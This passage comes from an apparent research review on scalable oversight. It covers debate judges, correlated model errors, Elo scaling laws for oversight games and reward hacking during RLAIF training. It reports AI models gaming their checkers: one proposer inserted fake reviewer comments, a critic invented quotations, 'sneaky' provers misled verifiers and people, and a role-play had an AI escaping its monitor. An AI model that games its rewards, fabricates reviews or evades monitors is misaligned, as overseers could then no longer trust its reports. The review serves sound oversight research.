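Experienced people take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that developers who supervise coding agents assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. The bank program with the double withdrawal could pass every test that sends one request at a time.

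### When the AI is better almost everywhere

A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by finding a group of cases where people still outperformed the AI. That group is likely to shrink as AI raters improve. If people kept their 10.8-point lead on only 1% of cases, they would add about 0.1 points to overall accuracy.

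*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from lay raters was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for combining them reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from zero.

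People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78% accuracy. Those questions were hard to identify because GPT-5-mini's confidence was a much poorer guide than the fact-checker's had been. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

This matters for oversight because people could contribute most on the deception tasks. On one of them, lay raters scored slightly higher than the model (83.3% to 81.7%). They tended to notice attempts at social manipulation, while the model was better at detecting technical threats.

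Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where the model was least confident. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. But it rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically unclear 5.3 points where it was wrong, so raters were mostly adopting good suggestions and seldom catching bad ones, the same problem the DeepMind team had found.

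The team also had the model split questions into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. This added 25 points on questions about long texts but none on deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subquestions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people who might have recognised the deception were never asked about it.

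The raters in this study were not experts, and experts might well add more, particularly on the science questions. Jain and colleagues also give two reasons to keep people involved. AI systems may retain odd weaknesses that people don't share. They may also learn to sabotage the rating process, and institutions have much more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest models. Both reasons depend on people and AI making different errors, so they hold even if people are less accurate on average.

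They also argue that people's values keep changing, so an AI system would have to consult people to learn what they want in new situations. That gives people a lasting role in setting the standard, but it doesn't show that people can tell whether a 2,000-line program meets it.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

If people add little, a second AI model might supply the different errors instead. To find out, researchers need to measure how much models' errors overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

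k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

The observed overlap is the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong, and the expected overlap is what that share would be if their errors were independent. For the person and checker in the worked example, the expected overlap is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. With independent errors the observed overlap is also 0.62, so k = 0. With shared errors it is 0.90, so k = 0.74. For multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each option.

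On this measure, more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions where the models are right and the answer key is wrong.

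Shared errors distort the verdicts of AI judges, because a judge that would make the same mistake marks a wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overestimated models weaker than themselves. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, a model's similarity to the judge predicted a higher score even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

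The effect is largest when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced the answer itself. The comparison accounts for some models accepting more answers in general and some errors being easier to miss.

Adding more models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

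Forecasting shows a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research that didn't use the same questions.

Confidence may not expose shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared on hard science questions. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from just 46 questions. If this pattern holds more widely, some errors would pass both tests described so far, since the models would neither disagree nor report low confidence.

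Models that differ can help each other, even when the helper is weaker. Goel and colleagues took 12 pairs of models and trained the stronger model in each pair on the weaker one's answers. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two differed more.

Developers can also try to make errors differ. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) does this for formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. A model writes the specification twice, in two deliberately different formal languages, and software checks whether the versions agree. When both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 21.9% of the time on one set of programming tasks, compared with 25.2% for two versions in a single language. On a harder set, the rate was 5.7%, compared with 10.1% for a single language.

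## How far behind the model can the judge be?

In debate, the judge is supposed to be weaker than the models it judges. Nobody can yet test how a person would judge a model that far exceeds every human expert, so researchers create a smaller capability gap on questions whose answers they already know. They do this in several ways, each giving the judge a different kind of weakness.

### Making a judge weaker

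The simplest way to put the judge behind the debaters is to let only them read a long article. The judge sees just the question and the passages they quote. Researchers then know exactly what the judge is missing. But the judge lacks only information, and might answer the question easily if it could read the article.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (July 2024), Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 for the debaters and tested four judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, debate made every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, more accurate than it was alone. But all four did best when they could read the article.

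A second way is to use a smaller or older model as the judge, which creates a gap in skill as well. Kenton and colleagues tested this on questions where the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, such as maths and logic problems. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. The researchers think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was already as capable as the debaters. They add that developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, so even a capable model may have little practice at judging debates. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

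*FormalJudge* (2026) paired Qwen-2.5 judges of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, with agents of the same four sizes, and asked the judges to detect deception in records of the agents' work. Ordinary judges became less accurate as the agents grew, and the smaller judges did worse than the larger ones. When the judges could use formal verification, in which software checks precisely stated conditions, even the smallest did well against the largest agents. A checker's capability therefore depends on its tools as well as its size. It also depends on training, which can make a new small model better than an old large one.

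Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses a model that is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to do the task with the model's help, and researchers use the experts' answers to judge how well they succeeded. Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022, in which people questioned a chatbot. Sandwiching captures a real difference in human knowledge, but it requires experts who are still better than the model. Kenton and colleagues replaced the experts with an answer key and the non-experts with weak models, which is cheaper but no longer tests people.

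Researchers can also pick a debater that ranks above the judge on general benchmarks. This covers many abilities at once but doesn't reveal how large the gap is on the task in question. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the underlying assumption explicit. It gives the judge a capability κ_J and two advising models capabilities κ_1 and κ_2, and assumes that each one's accuracy when working alone is

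accuracy = f(κ),

where f is the same increasing function for all three. In the weaker version of the assumption, κ_J is below the larger of κ_1 and κ_2. In the stronger version, it is below both.

A single number can't capture a model's capability, because a model that beats another on one task may lose to it on a different one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's o3-mini was good at naming the errors in science solutions but did very poorly on a small set of law questions. Whether o3-mini is weaker than another model therefore depends on which of these tasks it has to judge.

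### Elo ratings for oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) separates general ability from skill at oversight. It treats oversight as a game between a checker, called the Guard, and a model trying to get past it, called the Houdini. Each model has one rating for general ability and, for each game, one rating as Guard and one as Houdini.

All these are Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If a player's opponent is rated d points higher, the player's expected score is

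1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

The expected score depends only on the difference d between the two ratings. With equal ratings, d = 0 and the expected score is 50%. A 200-point deficit gives about 24%, a 400-point deficit gives 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%, and an 800-point deficit gives about 1%.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. If one model leads another by 400 points, people are expected to prefer its answer about 91% of the time. The gap doesn't measure how many of the stronger model's mistakes the weaker one would catch. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are an imperfect measure of intelligence and may partly reflect what users like.

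They expect skill at a game to depend on general ability g as follows:

- Below some level g_1, a model can't really play, and its game rating stays at a low plateau.
- Between g_1 and a higher level g_2, its game rating rises by α points for each extra point of general ability.
- Above g_2, it already plays as well as the game allows, so its rating stays at a high plateau.

They tested this on a counting game. Players take turns raising a count by between 1 and 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always brings the count to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can then reach the next of these numbers, or 21. The weakest models wrote programs that played badly, somewhat stronger models wrote better ones, and ratings levelled off once models had found this strategy.

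The effect of a gap in general ability depends heavily on where the models fall on the curve. If both models are above g_2 in their roles, a 400-point gap makes no difference to the result. Between the plateaus, with α = 2, a 400-point lead in general ability gives a model an 800-point lead in that role.

Engels and colleagues then had 14 models play four oversight games between February and April 2025. The games were debate, a party game about finding a hidden killer, an exercise in detecting sabotaged code, and a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape its monitor. Two of the games were each missing a different model. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, with a general rating of 1103, to GPT-4o, with 1377.

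Checkers with more general ability usually did better, but how much their opponents gained from general ability depended on the game. In debate and the escape role-play, checkers improved with general ability while their opponents' ratings stayed roughly flat. In the party game, both sides improved, but checkers improved faster. In the code exercise, stronger models were much better at sabotage but only slightly better at detecting it. Stronger saboteurs did better because their programming skill let them produce working sabotage more often. Their working sabotage was no harder to detect than that of weaker models.

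A stronger model argues better for both the true answer and the false one, so the two improvements may cancel out and produce the flat result for debaters. A judge could still be easier to fool when the better argument supports the false answer, which makes the flat result less reassuring.

Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a general gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game, 10.0% in the code exercise and 9.4% in the role-play. The debate figure is close to chance, whereas a checker acting at random would almost never win the other games.

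These estimates also extrapolate beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart and no pair had a 400-point gap. The researchers extended their fitted straight lines and assumed that neither side reached a plateau. In the code exercise, even the strongest saboteurs succeeded only about half the time against the weakest checkers, so an estimate of 10% depends heavily on how those lines continue. GPT-4o is far from the strongest model now available, and the lines may differ for its successors.

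### Oversight in several steps

A large gap might be easier to cross in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Their estimates for the four games already assume the best number of steps.

In their model, every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. More steps make each gap smaller but add another opportunity to fail. Suppose that a point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. Let G be the total gap, n the number of steps, and b the checker's rating advantage over an equally capable opponent. The chance of success is then

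P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − b)/400))]^n.

If G is 400 and neither side has an advantage (b = 0), one step succeeds about 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points makes oversight worse, because each step succeeds 24% of the time and both succeed only about 6% of the time.

Suppose the game gives the checker a 400-point advantage. This cancels the gap, so one step succeeds half the time. With two steps, each checker has a net advantage of 200 points and wins 76% of the time, so both succeed about 58% of the time. With three steps, the overall chance of success falls to about 56%. How far behind the first judge can be therefore depends on whether checking is easier than evading a checker of equal ability.

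The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that each success produces an overseer that can be trusted with the next step. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, so they couldn't test either assumption. A flaw that escapes the first checker might make the next overseer less willing to report similar flaws, which would make the calculated chance of success too high. The deceptive players were also ordinary models prompted to deceive, and a model trained to deceive could be a more dangerous opponent.

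### People and models judging the same debates

Most of these experiments use weak models in place of people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) compared the two in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited people through Prolific and kept 507 responses after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

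The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Before the debate, participants chose between a true and a false general statement, for example about whether anyone had built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market. The other was that the government had funded early research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Somebody who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to pick the second, which is false.

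The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal so they could see whether debate corrected mistaken judges and whether it misled judges who started out right. Each participant read one three-round debate, with at most 100 words per turn, and then answered the specific question again. The model judges in the table below received no instructions about what to believe.

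| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically clear only for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma. Two other small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also became less accurate, but those drops could be due to chance.

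Of the 92 people in the main debate condition, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Most of the improvement came from people with the false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Final accuracy across all 92 was 57.6%, which isn't clearly better than guessing on a two-choice question. The experiment is good evidence that debate can undo a mistaken first impression, but much weaker evidence that it makes people reliable judges.

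Accuracy did not improve among people who heard from a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group's average confidence rose from 58 to 68. The two groups' accuracy is hard to compare because 60% of the consultancy group started with the true general belief, compared with 51% of the debate group.

Combining several people's verdicts helped. The researchers formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and gave more weight to the more confident members. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear improvement, and increasing the panel from three copies to seven didn't help. This would be expected if the copies make the same mistakes.

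### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Carro and colleagues estimate the capability gap from the participants' lack of expertise and the models' positions on benchmark leaderboards. By this estimate, the gap was largest for people and the small open models and smallest for the commercial models. But when they measured each judge's accuracy before the debate, Gemma was far ahead of the human participants on these questions, probably because the relevant facts were in its training data. The researchers don't report the accuracy of the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, so readers can't calculate the gap between debater and judge on the task itself. They say they left this out because a debater assigned the false answer needs to be persuasive, which its own accuracy wouldn't measure.

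They tentatively suggest that debate works best with an intermediate gap in ability between judge and debater. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater to benefit, and the small models too weak to follow the arguments. Kenton and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. But GPT-5.2 improved, even though it is generally a stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4 and so should have been even closer to the debater. People improved the most, despite having one of the largest gaps.

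The researchers also suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks, which seems to fit better. The people had a lot to learn, and the commercial models had little room to improve. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped when they could classify solutions better than the unaided judge. But this doesn't explain why Gemma lost 25 points. Perhaps arguments easily sway a weak model away from an answer it would otherwise get right.

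The team also tried to make models behave more like mistaken people by telling them to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. People with false beliefs improved by 24 points. The instructions asked each model to stay true to its assigned view but revise it if the debate gave good enough reasons, so the results may show how a model balances two requests and be weak evidence of how it changes its mind.

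A weak model is therefore a poor substitute for a person even when the two start with similar scores. Whether the model benefits from a debate, as many of the judges Elasky and colleagues tested did, doesn't show whether people would. People gained more from debate here than any model did without instructions about its beliefs, but all five commercial models still ended up far more accurate than people.

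The human part of the study also has limits. The researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them, and the questions required unfamiliar facts more than long chains of reasoning. Developers have since released models stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, including Opus 4.6, and a more persuasive debater could help people more or mislead them more.

### Letting the judge check a few facts

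In a small experiment described in a 2026 online post, giving a judge a way to check facts made it do worse, which is surprising if lack of information is what holds a judge back. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about fictional countries, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The debaters could read descriptions of these countries, but the judge could not. The judge was either another copy of the 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and it could ask a separate model that had the text a few yes-or-no questions.

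When the judge could ask no questions, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates before the larger judge and 18.6% before the smaller one. These rates rose to 9.4% and 26.1% with two questions, then fell to 5.3% and 23.0% with five. When the larger judge could ask 20 questions, the dishonest debater won none of 39 debates.

The larger judge mostly went wrong because of bad answers from the model it consulted. In one case, the text said a penalty had been paid but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The judge asked whether the text said the penalty was paid "without dispute". The model answered no, when it should have answered that the text didn't address this, and the judge took the answer as evidence against the honest debater. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

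The 70B judge beat the 8B judge at every number of questions they both tried, so the experiment doesn't show that a more capable judge does worse. It suggests that having access to facts is different from knowing which facts to check. A reviewer of the bank program who could look up a single line might confirm that the balance check exists and approve the program without asking whether the account stays locked.

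It is also unclear how much the debates contributed, because the post reports no score for judges who saw only the two answers. In its published example, only the right answer gives specific figures, so a judge might have guessed correctly from the wording. The debaters were weak by 2026 standards, and stronger ones might make wrong arguments whose flaws are much harder to spot.

Kenton and colleagues similarly found that asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no clear difference or lowered their accuracy. They suspect that weak judges relied on their own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. If so, a judge needs some sense of when to trust its own checking.

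### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

All these experiments score only the judge's verdict, so a judge that rejects a bad solution for a bad reason gets full credit. *FindTheFlaws* lets researchers test separately whether a judge recognises that a solution is flawed and whether it finds the actual flaw. Its five datasets cover medicine, maths, science, programming and several specialised subjects, including law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Most of the flawed solutions come with a note from an expert, or a label in the solution itself, showing where the error is or what is wrong.

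Recchia and colleagues tested models released between late 2024 and May 2025, from GPT-4o to o3 and Claude Opus 4. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but it was worse at identifying the errors. Scoring only the verdicts would have made the three models look about equally capable as judges.

In the hardest test, arguments about computer programs reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of cases, compared with 26% for the human baseline. Some of the difficulty may come from the answer key, because experts often disagreed about what the flaw was. Another model decided whether each description of the flaw matched the expert's, which could favour certain styles of explanation.

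Researchers can also use the annotations to create capability gaps. On several of the tasks, Llama 3.3 70B did worst, another model did clearly better, and an expert or a third model did better still. Researchers can use Llama as the judge and the middle model as the proposer, then check the results against the experts' notes. This measures the gap on the task itself, which a leaderboard can't do. However, the errors are partly artificial. Experts wrote some and models produced others on request, so they may be easier to find than errors a model has learned to hide.

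The results also show how quickly sandwiching can run out of experts. On difficult medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80% of flawed solutions, while a single clinician under the same conditions identified it in 34%. Several clinicians working together had produced the answer key, so a group might have done much better than one. But sandwiching requires a model whose ability falls between a layperson's and an expert's, and an individual doctor could no longer serve as the expert for that model on this task. Stronger models have appeared since, so the shortage of suitable experts has probably worsened.

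## Does a checker stay competent when a model is trained against it?

Most of the experiments described so far tested checkers on proposals from models that had never trained on the checker's verdicts, and those proposals contained ordinary mistakes. When the verdicts are used as rewards, training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including some wrong answers, so the proposals come to contain more of the mistakes the checker misses. Its score on the old proposals may then be a very poor measure of how well it checks the new ones.

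### How a 2% error rate becomes 95%

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right. The checker accepts every right answer and 10 of the 500 wrong ones (2%). Of the 510 answers it accepts, 98% are right, so the checker looks excellent.

Suppose also that all 10 of those wrong answers got through because of one trick, such as a sentence claiming that an expert has already confirmed the result, and that this trick works on any question. The other 990 answers are honest attempts, and the checker accepts 500 of them. If each round of training makes a method more common in proportion to how often the checker accepts it, the odds of the trick against an honest attempt grow each round by a factor of

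1 / (500/990) = 1.98.

The trick appears in 1% of answers at first, about 24% after five rounds and about 90% after ten. By then only 5% of the model's answers are right. The checker hasn't changed, but it now accepts 95% of wrong answers, up from 2%.

Real training would also improve the honest attempts, which would slow the trick's spread. But the trick keeps spreading as long as honest attempts sometimes fail and the trick never does.

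For a checker that supplies rewards, competence therefore means a low error rate on the proposals that training will find. If π stands for the model's current way of answering, the error rate that matters is

e(π) = P(checker accepts | the answer is wrong and comes from π),

and a test before training measures it only for the π that the model starts with. How often a mistake occurs in that test matters less than whether the model can learn to cause it on purpose.

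### Training with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how this happens in practice. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the rewards instead of people. Reward hacking means exploiting mistakes in the reward. Zachary Kenton also led the 2024 study of weak judges.

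The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept unchanged throughout. The proposer, a stronger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, had to solve competition-style maths problems. The judge could solve about 67% of these problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

In the baseline, the judge read the proposer's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic first argued against the solution. One model played both proposer and critic under different instructions and trained in both roles. The judge voted eight times. The proposer's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. For comparison, the team also trained the proposer on the correct answers with no judge.

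They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge classifies correctly, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect checker scores 1, and a checker whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the worked example, the checker's score falls from 0.98 to 0.05 in ten rounds.

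In the baseline, too, rewards kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily and the proposer's accuracy peaked and then declined. The proposer had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

One published solution shows how this worked. A boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the task is to count the typing orders possible after that. The proposer assumed that letter 9 must come next, counted the possible sets of letters remaining from 1 to 7, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon.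 If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The proposer padded its solution with imaginary reviews, including the remark that "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob was the critic's name and this version had no critic. The judge repeated the proposer's argument and accepted 128.

With a critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for training on correct answers, so debate closed

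(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), had also found that judges became more accurate when debaters trained to win, but not when consultants trained to persuade without an opponent.

The absence of a decline matters more than the two extra points, because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline. Accuracy in debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and the researchers don't know why it stayed below the level reached with correct answers. They ran the baseline three times, debate four times and the comparison with correct answers once. They give a probability of 99.87% that debate has the higher peak, but concede that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to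 one problem as independent.

They also repeated the training using only a fifth of the problems. The model's skill at exploiting the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at maths did. They attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas different problems need different mathematics. This supports the worked example's assumption that one trick can work on almost any question.

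Two simpler remedies failed. The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words. A critique slowed the judge's decline, and a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With both, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and only a critique. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, and Elasky and colleagues had found much the same without training.

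### The critic learns to exploit the judge too

The critic also trains on the judge's verdicts, so it has the same incentive to exploit them. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. In a post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think the critic has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already seen, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack.

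Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped the collapse. Kenton and colleagues still think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. The limit also has a drawback, because a subtle flaw may take more than 150 words to explain.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. It pointed out real gaps in the proposer's reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real.

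Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a critic that lies. They compare it to a defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the truth, and they plan to keep only the proposer's first answer once training is over. This is reasonable if right answers still earn more than wrong ones. The average advantage of a right answer is

P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong),

which equals Youden's J. If a harsh critic gets the judge to reject 40% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, the advantage is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which still gives the proposer good reason to be right. One of the team's tests fits this. They told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy.

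A checker with a high average advantage can still fail during training, though. The checker in the worked example starts with an advantage of 0.98, but the trick still becomes dominant because the checker accepts it every time. The study also used the same model as proposer and critic, and it didn't test whether practice at bluffing as a critic makes that model less honest elsewhere.

Another test suggests that the judge can limit how much a good critic helps. The team used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions well when it was rewarded for doing so itself, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. In the experiments without training, how well critics classified solutions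 seemed to determine how much they helped, but better classification is of little use if the judge doesn't respond to it.

All these results come from maths problems with definite answers. The researchers expect a judge to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones where correctness is a matter of opinion. They also scored only the final answer, so a solution with bad reasoning could still count as correct. Their judge and proposer have similar designs and training data, unlike a human judge and a far more capable model.

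### Training the verifier as well

Instead of adding a critic, developers can retrain the checker on the mistakes that a model has found. Prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, work this way. The prover is the proposer, and the verifier is a less capable model that judges its solutions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried the method at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems.

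Two conditions define what the verifier should achieve. Let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts solution z to problem x and 0 if it rejects z.

- Completeness: for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution is correct and v = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in the same class of models and every problem x, if π′(x) is wrong, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Soundness is the strict version of competence under training. It requires the checker to reject every wrong answer that any model of the kind being trained could learn to give. No experiment can establish this for real language models, so Kirchner and colleagues accept a low error rate against a limited set of attacks instead.

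In each round, the researchers first train a fresh copy of the verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds. They then train the prover in two roles. It earns rewards for solutions that the verifier accepts, but these must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The new solutions go into the next verifier's training data.

The sneaky prover needed more training each round to find convincing wrong solutions. The researchers also trained separate provers to attack the verifiers. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing budget, some of these attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round. When it had a hundredth, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

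Still larger verifiers did not do better. A verifier with as much compute as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and one with a ten-thousandth as much made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out that badly chosen training settings were the cause. If they are right, making a verifier more capable can backfire when the extra capability comes from making it more like the prover.

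Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as the rounds went on. When the researchers trained a prover only to give correct answers, its solutions became much harder for people to check. But in a pilot study with design flaws, people judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately in later rounds, so the method had also produced a model that was better at misleading them.

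Making the helpful prover clearer also made it less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Its remedy, which Kirchner and colleagues had already suggested, is to train one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form the verifier can check. The paper reports no legibility tax with this arrangement.

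Kirchner and colleagues needed correct answers to train both the verifier and the prover, but oversight is most needed on questions whose answers nobody knows. They hope training on questions with known answers will carry over to other questions, but they tested only one dataset. Debate can train a proposer without an answer key, but the judge in the DeepMind study did not learn from its mistakes.

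### Selection without a plan to manipulate

Stuart Armstrong described the underlying danger in his 2018 critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. Suppose a human H asks several copies of an assistant for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. Distillation then trains the next assistant to produce plans that H accepts quickly. No copy needs to intend manipulation, but Armstrong argues that after a few more rounds the assistants will be extremely good at manipulating H, who by then has only those assistants to check with. Screening for corrupted assistants may not help, because it favours the ones that look uncorrupted, and a corrupted assistant may find it easier than an honest one to appear "more saintly than the saints".

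The same arithmetic applies in the worked example, where the trick appears in 1% of all answers but 2% of accepted ones. A model that learns from the first accepted answer to each question therefore uses the trick about twice as often.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment examined what selection does on its own, without any training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, and a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored them. The researchers then calculated which solution would win if the judge picked its favourite from n random draws. A solution ranked k-th from the bottom out of N wins with probability

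(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ,

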